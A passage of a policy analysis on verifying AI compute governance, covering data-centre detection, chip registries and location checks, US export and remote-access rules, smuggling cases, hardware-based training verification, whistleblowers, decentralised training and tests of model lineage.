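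The evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from a single test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to detect data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test therefore provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit rests on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They give no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how much a positive result would prove.

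The limit may also be too optimistic. Clymer's program judged images of places that someone had already selected, whereas a search has to find the places first. Epoch warns that its own search may miss many sites below 100 MW, which is ten times the size at which Clymer's program succeeded. Some larger buildings are also hard to identify, such as Amazon's standard design, which can house tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

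Electricity records offer a partly independent check. An AI data centre draws power at a steady rate day and night, unlike an office or a shop. But so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and there were an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 MW in 2023. Searching for steady loads above 10 MW therefore gives investigators only a list of candidates. They also need the electricity company to share its records, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in them.

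These estimates all assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if someone is, investigators can't rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Marlow's 30,000 chips are within that range. This is the best argument for a registry that begins at the factory. Once it covers every new chip, investigators only have to search for chips sold before the registry started, and those become less useful every year.

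### Locating a chip by signal timing

A registry entry becomes unreliable if someone can move the chip without telling anyone. Inspectors can visit to confirm a chip's location, but checking over the internet is much cheaper. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with its secret key. The signature shows which chip replied, and the reply time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

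Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second. If the reply arrives *t* seconds after the server sent its message, then

distance ≤ 200,000 × t / 2

with the division by two because the signal travels both ways. A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be anywhere on the Malay Peninsula but not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. Radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, so a careful verifier would use 300,000 km a second. That increases the maximum distance to 1,500 km, which still excludes mainland China.

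Network delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may just mean that the network was busy. A chip that never replies may have been smuggled, but it could also be broken or on a network that its owner has deliberately cut off from the internet. Someone has to use other means to investigate chips that reply slowly or not at all.

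The method depends on the secret key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location, and they think on-chip location checks probably require better protection against tampering. Transformer reports that developers have demonstrated the technique on H100s, but a demonstration with cooperative owners is a weak test of whether it can withstand a government that wants to defeat it.

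Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips pass the check because they are in Malaysia. The US Commerce Department began to address this gap in November 2026 with a rule on remote access to large clusters.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The US Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December, the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It isn't law yet, because both houses still have to pass the defence bill, which they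 have done every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it.

The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism on these chips. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

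Infobae, relaying a report by *MIT Technology Review*, describes three ways to comply: site inspections, sworn statements by companies or signals from the chips. The signals are the hardest to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, found in September that they were also the cheapest. Sworn statements are much weaker, since a company that diverts chips will presumably lie about it, though prosecutors could then charge it with making a false statement. How much the act achieves will depend largely on which of the three methods the department accepts.

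The industry's position has shifted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course the company could meet them, but never put this in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas compute providers to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies what chips a customer has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company will also check sites after delivery.

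Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 Nvidia chips so far. Epoch estimates that CoreWeave, a single American compute provider, had about 520,000 at the end of 2025, so coverage is still low. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the sales that its software is supposed to be used to monitor. A government that relied on the software would want to run some of the checks itself.

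### What smuggling cases have shown

American prosecutors have so far had to trace chips without any of this. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using false shipping papers to hide what the shipments contained and where they were going. An important link to the buyers was the more than $50 million that Hsu and the company had received in bank transfers originating in China.

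Hsu pleaded guilty in October 2025, a year after the first exports, which is quick for a criminal case but longer than a 96-day training run. At $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, $160 million buys 4,000 to 5,300 chips, few enough to fit in a building below the limit of satellite detection.

A larger case concerns Supermicro, an American server assembler. In 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, and two other people over Nvidia hardware allegedly smuggled to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* values the hardware at $2.5 billion, while Epoch says the indictment alleges at least $500 million and possibly up to $2.5 billion. At $50,000 per chip for complete servers, that is between 10,000 and 50,000 chips. The higher figure would be more than enough for Marlow's run. A dishonest employee at an assembler can falsify the sales records that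 investigators need most.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how a registry could help. Epoch cites an allegation that Megaspeed's data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had ordered from Nvidia. Anyone with the sales records and a count of the installed chips could have noticed the difference, even without knowing where the missing chips had gone. Megaspeed, which is under criminal investigation in the US, says it complies with export law.

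Tracing chips also requires governments to cooperate. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwanese authorities raided the offices of Supermicro and two of its suppliers, while Singaporean authorities seized a $42 million mansion linked to alleged smugglers. Sellers and shippers are usually easier to prosecute than whoever runs the chips in China, and a US conviction doesn't recover chips that have already left the country.

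### Objections to tracking

A timing check limits the privacy risk because it can reveal only a chip's general location and doesn't need access to what the chip is computing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, argues that chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use, so a location signal adds little. The security risk deserves more attention. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the new feature. The risk depends on how chipmakers build the feature, which is a good reason to have outsiders test the design before the department makes it compulsory.

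Trade associations first want proof that the technology works at a global scale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test it at that scale without deploying it. A sensible approach would be to start with new chips in a few countries and publish how often honest customers fail the check.

Sovereignty is a more serious problem. A registry in Washington would let the US government see where its allies keep their computing power, soon after it cut off their access to Anthropic's models. Foreign customers also fear that a chip that can report its position could be shut down remotely. Nvidia opposed such "kill switches" in August 2025 (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025), a few days after Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips. The Chip Security Act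 would not allow anyone to disable a chip. Foster's plan for next year comes much closer to a kill switch, because whoever issues the licences could refuse to renew them. Allies would have better reason to accept a registry if an international body held it and each country could run its own timing servers.

Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a safe threshold has to fall over time. One proposed treaty that Koopmanschap and Barten review would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach that limit in 29 days, and satellites would probably miss it. The treaty would therefore start monitoring at 16 H100s, which fit in two servers. A registry still works at that scale because it tracks each chip individually, but it has to cover many more owners, and small thefts matter more. Finding sites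 that small by searching for buildings is nearly impossible. Consumer graphics cards, which the analysis leaves out, may eventually need tracking too.

Chips made outside the tracked supply chain are a bigger gap in the registry. Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper, and its chips would enter an international registry only if Beijing agreed. Satellite images can reveal data centres without that agreement. Epoch AI found Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, and its *AI data centers updates* show that its estimate of the site's capacity fell from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents in November. The lower figure is only 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, and Chinese customers owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. The gap is tolerable for now if the aim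 is to notice the largest training runs, but it would be much less tolerable under a treaty that had to cover every run above 10²⁴ operations. Secret chip factories are a more distant concern, since Koopmanschap and Barten think they are infeasible today for frontier chips.

The results would have to be acted on by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. An officer who inspected two data centres a week would cover about 100 a year and have no time for anything else. Timing checks would help by clearing most chips automatically, so that the officer could concentrate on those that reply late or not at all. But if 1% of a million chips failed the check on a given day, the officer would still have 10,000 to account for. The bureau needs more people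 in the region before it can make much use of a better list of suspect chips.

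## Establishing who ran a training run and what was trained

Suppose an export control officer does reach the data centre in country B and finds all 30,000 chips where the registry lists them. The officer still has to find out who rented them from the compute provider for those four months and what the chips computed.

The owners and users of computing hardware often differ in ordinary business. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia, in a deal worth around $100 million. American rules barred those chips from China but generally allowed Chinese companies to rent them elsewhere. The Indonesian operator reportedly bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

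### Customer checks

"Know your customer" rules require banks to find out who their customers are before opening an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed similar rules for cloud computing in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (BIS, 2024). Cloud providers would have to collect each customer's name, address, email addresses, phone numbers, internet addresses, and means and source of payment. They would also have to verify the identity of foreign customers and their "beneficial owners", the individuals who exercise substantial control over a customer or own at least 25% of it. Providers would keep these records for two years after the account was closed or last used, and would report any foreign customer that trained a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

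Marlow's subsidiary shows what such checks might catch. Its only listed director is a lawyer with forty other companies, so a provider that relied on the company register would record the lawyer's name. If Marlow has thousands of shareholders, no individual owns 25% of the subsidiary through it either. The test of substantial control should identify Marlow's managers, but only if the provider investigates instead of accepting what the customer writes on the form. The source of the money is harder to disguise, because four months' rent at $2 an hour per chip comes to about $173 million, and a lawyer's shell company would need an outside source for that much.

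Some companies told the department that skilled attackers would get past identity checks. That is probably true of someone renting one server with a stolen credit card, but it is less convincing for a customer renting 30,000 chips, who negotiates with the provider's managers for weeks and expects the provider to build to suit its needs.

The proposal's coverage was a bigger weakness. It applied to American providers but not to their foreign subsidiaries. It would cover a provider in country B only if that provider resold an American company's computing power. The American company would then have to require the reseller to make the same checks, and drop it if it didn't. American customers would hand over their details, but nobody would have to verify them unless a foreign owner or user was involved.

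The department left the model size that would trigger a report to be set in later rules. Until then, a 2023 executive order required reports only for runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster in a single data centre with a top speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. Marlow's 30,000 H100s reach only about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second at the precision common in training, so its run would have gone unreported despite passing 10²⁶ operations.

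The proposal never took effect. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. Two months later, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as unfinished.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The United States has reintroduced customer checks through its export rules. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in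 each number it handles. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for about 16,000 units, and the threshold is about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports the same threshold.

A cluster of 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers clusters far smaller than those used for frontier training. Counting chips also suits a check that has to happen in advance, because a provider knows how many chips a customer wants when they sign the contract, but can only know the number of operations once the customer has performed them.

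The rule covers customers outside the restricted countries that train models for a company inside them, and any subsidiary whose ultimate parent is there. Exporters are expected to keep records of the foreign data centre's own customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). According to Katten, if the data centre will not or cannot provide the information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use until it resolves the doubt. A data centre in Malaysia that wants more Nvidia chips therefore has a strong reason to ask who its customers are, even if Malaysian law does not require it.

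Nvidia had set a looser limit of its own. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the company would stop selling to buyers that rent more than half their chips to Chinese firms. Under that limit alone, a provider with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese firms, about 65 times what the new rule allows without a licence.

The rule depends on where a customer comes from, which has little to do with how dangerous its model is. If country A isn't on the restricted list, the provider in B can rent Marlow all 30,000 chips without a licence. The provider would still have to check that Marlow wasn't Chinese-owned, and A's regulator could ask for the result.

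It is unclear whether the rule will survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had earlier advised that export controls did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The department had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House passed that bill in January by 369 votes to 22 (CM Trade Law, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but as of July the Senate had not voted on its own version. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that the bill leaves the choice of chips, countries and licence conditions to the department. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

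Congress may settle the matter through another bill with provisions on remote access, the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The rule's first real test comes in mid-February 2027. By then, data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies must have a licence to continue, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

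### What a provider's silence is worth

A provider that checks its customers knows when one of them is renting 30,000 chips, and can tell the authorities. In the framework of Baker and colleagues, the party that has to prove its compliance can be a company or a government that answers for the companies on its territory. A provider that should have seen a breach but didn't report it therefore becomes a suspect, as does a host government that received a report and kept it secret. If the provider reports promptly, suspicion falls on the customer.

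The strength of this inference depends on how much an honest provider would have noticed. Suppose that 10% of providers would help a tenant hide a breach and would never report one, while honest providers notice and report 90% of breaches. When investigators discover a breach that the provider didn't report, the chance that the provider was complicit is

P(complicit | no report) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 0.53

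If tenants encrypt their work, so that honest providers notice only 10% of breaches, the same calculation gives 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90), or 11%, barely above the starting figure of 10%. An investigator who treated silence as a sign of guilt would be accusing an honest company about 89% of the time.

This kind of encryption is an ordinary product called "confidential computing". The tenant's code, data and weights stay encrypted except inside protected parts of the hardware, and the provider can't read them. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want that, so buying it isn't suspicious. The provider can still count the chips, the hours and the electricity. It can work out that 30,000 H100s running for four months at 40% of their top speed perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, but not whether the tenant was training a new model or running an existing one for millions of users.

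The sensible response is to make providers report what they can see. A law could require them to report any rental big enough to perform 10²⁶ operations, and the authorities could then ask the tenant what it used the chips for. An honest provider could comply no matter how well the tenant encrypted its work, so the absence of a report would again be strong evidence.

Some providers would rather not know what their customers do. The 2024 proposal covered this by defining knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, which officials could infer from a company's "willful avoidance of facts". The November rule goes further by treating a data centre that can't answer like one that refuses. That seems fair for questions about who owns a customer, because encryption doesn't hide ownership, but it would not be fair if a later rule applied the same presumption to the content of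 encrypted work.

Reports can mislead investigators too. A complicit provider may denounce its tenant as soon as it hears of an investigation, so a report made before anyone asked deserves much more weight than one made after. Nervous providers may also report everybody. American banks filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could follow up. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would keep the number of reports manageable for now, because few tenants rent that much compute.

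The inference is weakest against governments. If B has no law that requires providers to report, its officials may honestly have heard nothing.

### Evidence from the machines

The people who write contracts and reports may be lying, so researchers have looked for ways to get evidence from the hardware. The four main methods work best in combination.

#### Signed certificates

The secret key that a chip uses to sign its replies in a location check can also certify the software it runs. At startup, a feature called secure boot lets the chip run its basic software only if the manufacturer has signed it. The hardware then computes a hash of the program it has loaded, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs the hash with the key. Anyone who can check the signature knows that a genuine chip loaded that exact program. If the program also records hashes of the training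 data and of the weights at regular intervals, the certificates document the training run from start to finish.

A certificate identifies a chip and a program but not the tenant, so investigators still need the provider's records of who was renting that chip on that date. Baker and colleagues think built-in chip features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method, but they warn of severe security problems, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust. Owners might have to replace insecure chips altogether.

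#### Network taps

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange numbers, including the corrections each has calculated for the model's weights. A tap on the cables between them can record some of this traffic. Inspectors then run the declared program on a small cluster that both sides trust and compare the traffic it produces with the recording. This method is attractive because it doesn't require trusting the chips being inspected. Technicians could also fit some versions of the tap to existing data centres. However, it is difficult to prove that the recorded traffic came from the declared work and nothing else.

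#### Power measurement

Electricity meters show how hard a data centre's chips worked. Inspectors estimate how much power the declared work should have used and check whether the meters recorded more. If the declared work accounts for 60% of what the chips could have done, but the meters show them running near full power throughout, the remaining use still has to be explained.

Power readings are hard to fake when inspectors control the meters, but they are imprecise. At a company with a million H100-equivalents, a 3% error is as large as Marlow's entire run.

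#### Re-running part of the training

At regular intervals, the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else needed to resume training. It also records the code and data used between checkpoints. An inspector picks an interval at random, repeats the training from the earlier checkpoint using these records, and checks whether the result matches the later checkpoint. Researchers call this kind of record a proof of learning.

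The amount of computing needed for a check depends on how finely the developer divides the run. If a run of 10²⁶ operations has 1,000 intervals, repeating ten of them takes 10²⁴ operations, which would occupy 1,000 H100s for 29 days. Ten may also be too few, since a check of ten would miss every falsified interval about nine times out of ten if the developer had falsified 1% of them. With 100,000 intervals, an inspector could check 300 with less computing than those ten required. But each checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters takes up roughly 10 terabytes, so the developer would have to store about a million terabytes. At $20 per terabyte, the disks would cost $20 million, which is a large but not absurd expense compared with the $138 million cost of renting the chips.

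An exact match is also hard to get. Chips add up long lists of numbers in varying order and round slightly differently each time, so repeating a training run produces slightly different weights even when the developer reported it honestly. Inspectors can allow some tolerance, but a dishonest developer can then try to keep the discrepancies within it.

### How many chips to check

Repeating part of a run works only if the developer declared the run, and Marlow declared nothing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system that covers this case. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, which an inspector can retrieve later. The developer must then show training records that lead to those weights. If nobody can produce such records, the chip took part in an undeclared run. Officials also monitor the supply of chips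 so that nobody can assemble a large cluster outside the system.

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of all chips hold evidence of a breach and an inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

P(found) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of chips hold evidence of a breach, an inspector who checks 300 chips chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding it. The chance that all 300 checks miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%.

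| Share of chips holding evidence | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The number of checks needed to find evidence depends on the share of chips that hold it, and hardly at all on the total number of chips. If 1% hold evidence, checking 300 chips works as well for a country with a million as for a company with 30,000. But that 1% is 10,000 chips in the country and 300 in the company, so the same sample catches only much bigger breaches in the country. Marlow's 30,000 chips are 0.15% of the world's 20 million or so H100-equivalents. Finding at least one of Marlow's chips with 95% probability takes about 2,000 checks, or about 10,000 if only one in five still has a usable snapshot.

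The arithmetic also assumes that inspectors choose each chip at random from a complete list, which is one reason to want a registry. If the owner chooses the chips, the sample is worthless. Sampling by building is nearly as bad, because the chips from one training run sit together. An inspector who takes all 300 chips from a single data centre learns only whether that building hosted the run. A proper sample would be spread over hundreds of sites, and someone would have to visit them or arrange for the chips to respond remotely.

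### What exists so far

Certificates are the most developed approach. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that the company now requires some foreign providers to install, became generally available in May 2026. It uses signed certificates on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips to confirm that the components are genuine and that nobody has tampered with their configuration, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). These checks help catch a swapped chip, but they don't identify the user or the model.

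Researchers have already defeated certificates on current servers. In the TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, they used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the data passing between a server's main processor and its memory. They extracted the keys that Intel processors use to sign certificates, and showed that an attacker could then run AI work without protection while appearing to pass Nvidia's checks. The attack requires physical access to the server, which is reassuring for a bank that rents from a reputable provider but much less reassuring for an inspector, because the owner of the data centre may be the one cheating.

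Re-running training has worked on small models. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had the original trainer record how it rounded its results, which let them reproduce training exactly on different types of Nvidia chip for models of up to 117 million parameters. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes checks that caught every attack then known against proofs of learning. However, a model with a trillion parameters is more than 8,000 times larger than those 117-million-parameter models and trains on tens of thousands of chips at once. A government that wanted to cheat would also put more effort into new attacks than academics have.

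Taps and power meters are less developed as inspection tools. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed suitable taps, trusted clusters, sensors and tamper-proof enclosures among the things yet to be designed, built or identified. They expected cheats to be able to bypass both the chip features and the external devices without substantial further progress, and they called for pilot programmes and teams that try to break the systems. A treaty signed now would therefore have to depend mainly on people.

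### Insiders

Insiders can provide information that can't be obtained from the hardware, such as which executive ordered the run or why a shell company was used. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and a large training run involves many people who could report through one.

If 200 people know about a breach and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%, so a careful offender will tell as few people as possible. Keeping that number small is difficult for a company that has to run 30,000 chips, but easier if most of the staff believe the project is legal.

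The EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous tips in November 2025. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation by their employers. The protection extends to contractors and suppliers' staff, so it could cover a technician at a compute provider who reports a customer's breach.

California's protection for AI whistleblowers is narrower. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, but it covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what the company is doing about a report. The people with the best evidence of who paid for a secret run are probably not on the safety team, so SB 53 probably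 wouldn't protect them. An accountant who notices $173 million going to a shell company, for example, would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Neither law protects an engineer in a country whose government ordered the breach. The 1% chance that any one person reports it might fall to 0.01%, because a report could mean prison for the engineer or trouble for the family. If 200 people knew about the breach, the chance of at least one report would then be 2%, and hiring more people wouldn't raise it much because they would all fear the same government.

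Inspectors can interview staff instead of waiting for them to come forward, but fear affects interviews too. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad for the interviews. By late January 2003 the inspectors had asked 11 people for interviews in Baghdad, and all of them had insisted on having an Iraqi official present. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles, though many observers had taken these refusals as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Scientists in a dictatorship refuse private interviews whether or not there is anything to hide, so a refusal is weak evidence, as is a provider's failure to report anything when it can't see encrypted work.

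Tips can also be false. A dismissed employee may want revenge, and a company may want a rival's training run halted. But inspectors can test a tip with few checks. If an informant names the building where Marlow trained its model, and one in five of the chips there still holds a snapshot, checking 14 chips gives a 96% chance of finding one. Without the tip, inspectors would need about 10,000 checks worldwide. Even an anonymous informant who could never testify in court can therefore be very useful for deciding where to look.

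### Training spread over many owners

It is easier to establish who ran a training run and what was trained when the chips are in one place and have one owner. But developers can also train a model on chips that belong to many people and communicate over the ordinary internet. Each participant trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends the others a summary of how the weights have changed. The participants combine these summaries and continue training.

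In March 2026 a group called Covenant AI published Covenant-72B, a language model that it described as the product of the largest such run so far. The model has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave without permission, and a public blockchain kept track of the participants. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which gives

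6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

That is about 200 times less than 10²⁶, but the gap may close. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, which works out at 6 × 10²² operations. The record grew about eightfold in 16 months, and at that rate a decentralised run would reach 10²⁶ in 2029. Two runs are a poor basis for a forecast, but internet speeds probably won't prevent a run of that size. An uncompressed update for a model the size of Covenant-72B is 144 gigabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to send over a 1-gigabit connection, and participants shorten this by compressing their updates heavily.

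Most of the rules described above are written for a single large cluster. The 2023 executive order counted only clusters in one data centre. The November rule adds up capacity across linked data centres that share their work. But a supplier needs a licence only if it knows about the prohibited use, and each owner may know only about its own site. A network tap or power meter at one site would record a small, unremarkable job.

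It is also less clear who the operator is. In a project like Covenant-72B, the best candidate is whoever chooses the model and data and organises how the updates are combined. The participants supply computing power and may not know how large the whole run is. In this case the operator is easy to identify because Covenant AI published its work under its own name.

A training run with many willing participants would be hard to keep secret. Each participant holds a copy of the weights, so a snapshot from any one participant's chips is evidence of the whole run. If 300 separate owners take part and each has a 1% chance of telling the authorities, there is a 95% chance that at least one will.

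A single company that pretends to be many customers avoids that risk. Marlow could rent 100 chips from each of 300 providers under different names. The slow connections between providers would reduce its training speed somewhat, but every contract would be far below the November rule's threshold, and each provider would see a modest customer paying about $576,000 for four months. No provider would have anything to report, so the lack of reports wouldn't show that no large training run had taken place. The payments would still lead back to Marlow, but someone would have to compare the records of all 300 providers to see the pattern, and the 2024 proposal would have left each provider holding only its own records.

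## Tracing a finished model to its origins

If Marlow hides its training run among 300 compute providers, investigators may have no lead until it releases the model. They can then check whether that model derives from an earlier one. A model's lineage is the record of the earlier models, data and modifications it derives from. Marlow could hand over that record, but a company with something to hide would probably falsify it, so investigators need ways to test the model itself.

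A model B can derive from a model A in two ways. B's developer may have copied A's weights and trained them further (fine-tuning), or trained its own model on A's outputs without having A's weights (distillation). A fine-tuned copy may be evidence of theft, and even a lawful modification can carry legal duties. Distillation weakens rules based on compute, because the new model (the "student") gets some of its ability from computing that the developer of the old one (the "teacher") paid for. The student can therefore be more dangerous than regulators would expect from the compute used in its own training.

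Most tests of lineage start by assuming that the two models are unrelated (the null hypothesis). They produce a p-value, the probability of evidence at least as strong as that observed if the null hypothesis is true.

| Method | Access needed | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Weights of both models | Each model started from its own random weights |
| Training order | B's token probabilities and A's training records | B is independent of A's training run |
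| Output agreement | Answers from B, A and unrelated models | B agrees with A no more than with unrelated models |
| Planted fingerprint | Answers from B and a secret key | B reflects the real key no more than decoy keys |
| Distillation test | B's token probabilities, an earlier version of B and A's outputs | A stands out from other possible teachers by no more than a set margin |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the models are unrelated, not the probability that they are unrelated. An inspectorate that compared a suspect model with 1,000 unrelated models and counted every p-value below 0.01 as a match should expect ten false matches. With a cut-off of 10⁻⁸, the chance of any false match would be about 1 in 100,000.

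### When investigators have the weights

The strongest evidence that one model was derived from another comes from comparing their weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on the fact that the units inside a layer of a language model have no natural order. Shuffling them along with their connections leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The random numbers at the start of training largely determine what each unit does, so there is no reason for the 500th unit in one model to resemble the 500th unit in an unrelated one. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but does not reorder them.

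The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. An investigator can get a p-value by shuffling one model's units at random 99 times. If the original order fits better than all 99 shuffled orders, the p-value is 0.01. A version based on rank correlation doesn't need shuffling and can produce far smaller p-values.

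Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the rank-correlation version identified all of them, with p-values too small for a computer to store. It still worked on Llemma, whose developers had trained it on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of Llama 2's original training. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, derived from Llama 2-70B, as Mistral's chief executive had already acknowledged. Meta's later model Llama 3.1-70B tested as unrelated to Llama 2-70B (p = 0.57), so a shared developer doesn't trigger the test. Two models the team trained on the same text from different random starts also tested as independent, so shared data doesn't trigger it either.

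The basic test is easy to cheat. Marlow could shuffle the units after fine-tuning, and its copy would look unrelated. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test around a common type of layer in which each unit has two sets of incoming weights. Anyone shuffling the units apparently has to move both sets together, or the model stops working properly. The test matches the two models' units once by each set and checks whether the matchings agree. Shuffling doesn't affect that agreement. The test still detected the relationship after the team had retrained any one of a model's 32 such layers from scratch. It has no mathematical guarantee, but on 141 unrelated pairs its results were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values should be.

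Neither test shows whether B came from A, A came from B, or both came from a third model, although release dates will often settle that. Both tests also classify a distilled model as independent, because it started from its own random weights. A developer that keeps its weights secret would have to show them to somebody for either test, which probably requires a court order or a very trusted inspector.

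### When investigators can only ask questions

Investigators can test a suspect model's origins even if it is available only as an online service. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same random, unfinished pieces of text to the suspect, the possible parent and a set of unrelated "control" models. They count how often the possible parent and each control produce the same next token as the suspect. If the possible parent matches the suspect significantly more often than every control does, they conclude that the suspect derives from it.

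One study tested more than 600 public models with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the relationships it reported between models were real (precision), and it found 80–90% of the real relationships (recall). Up to a tenth of the reported relationships were therefore false, which is tolerable for choosing whom to investigate but not for imposing a penalty.

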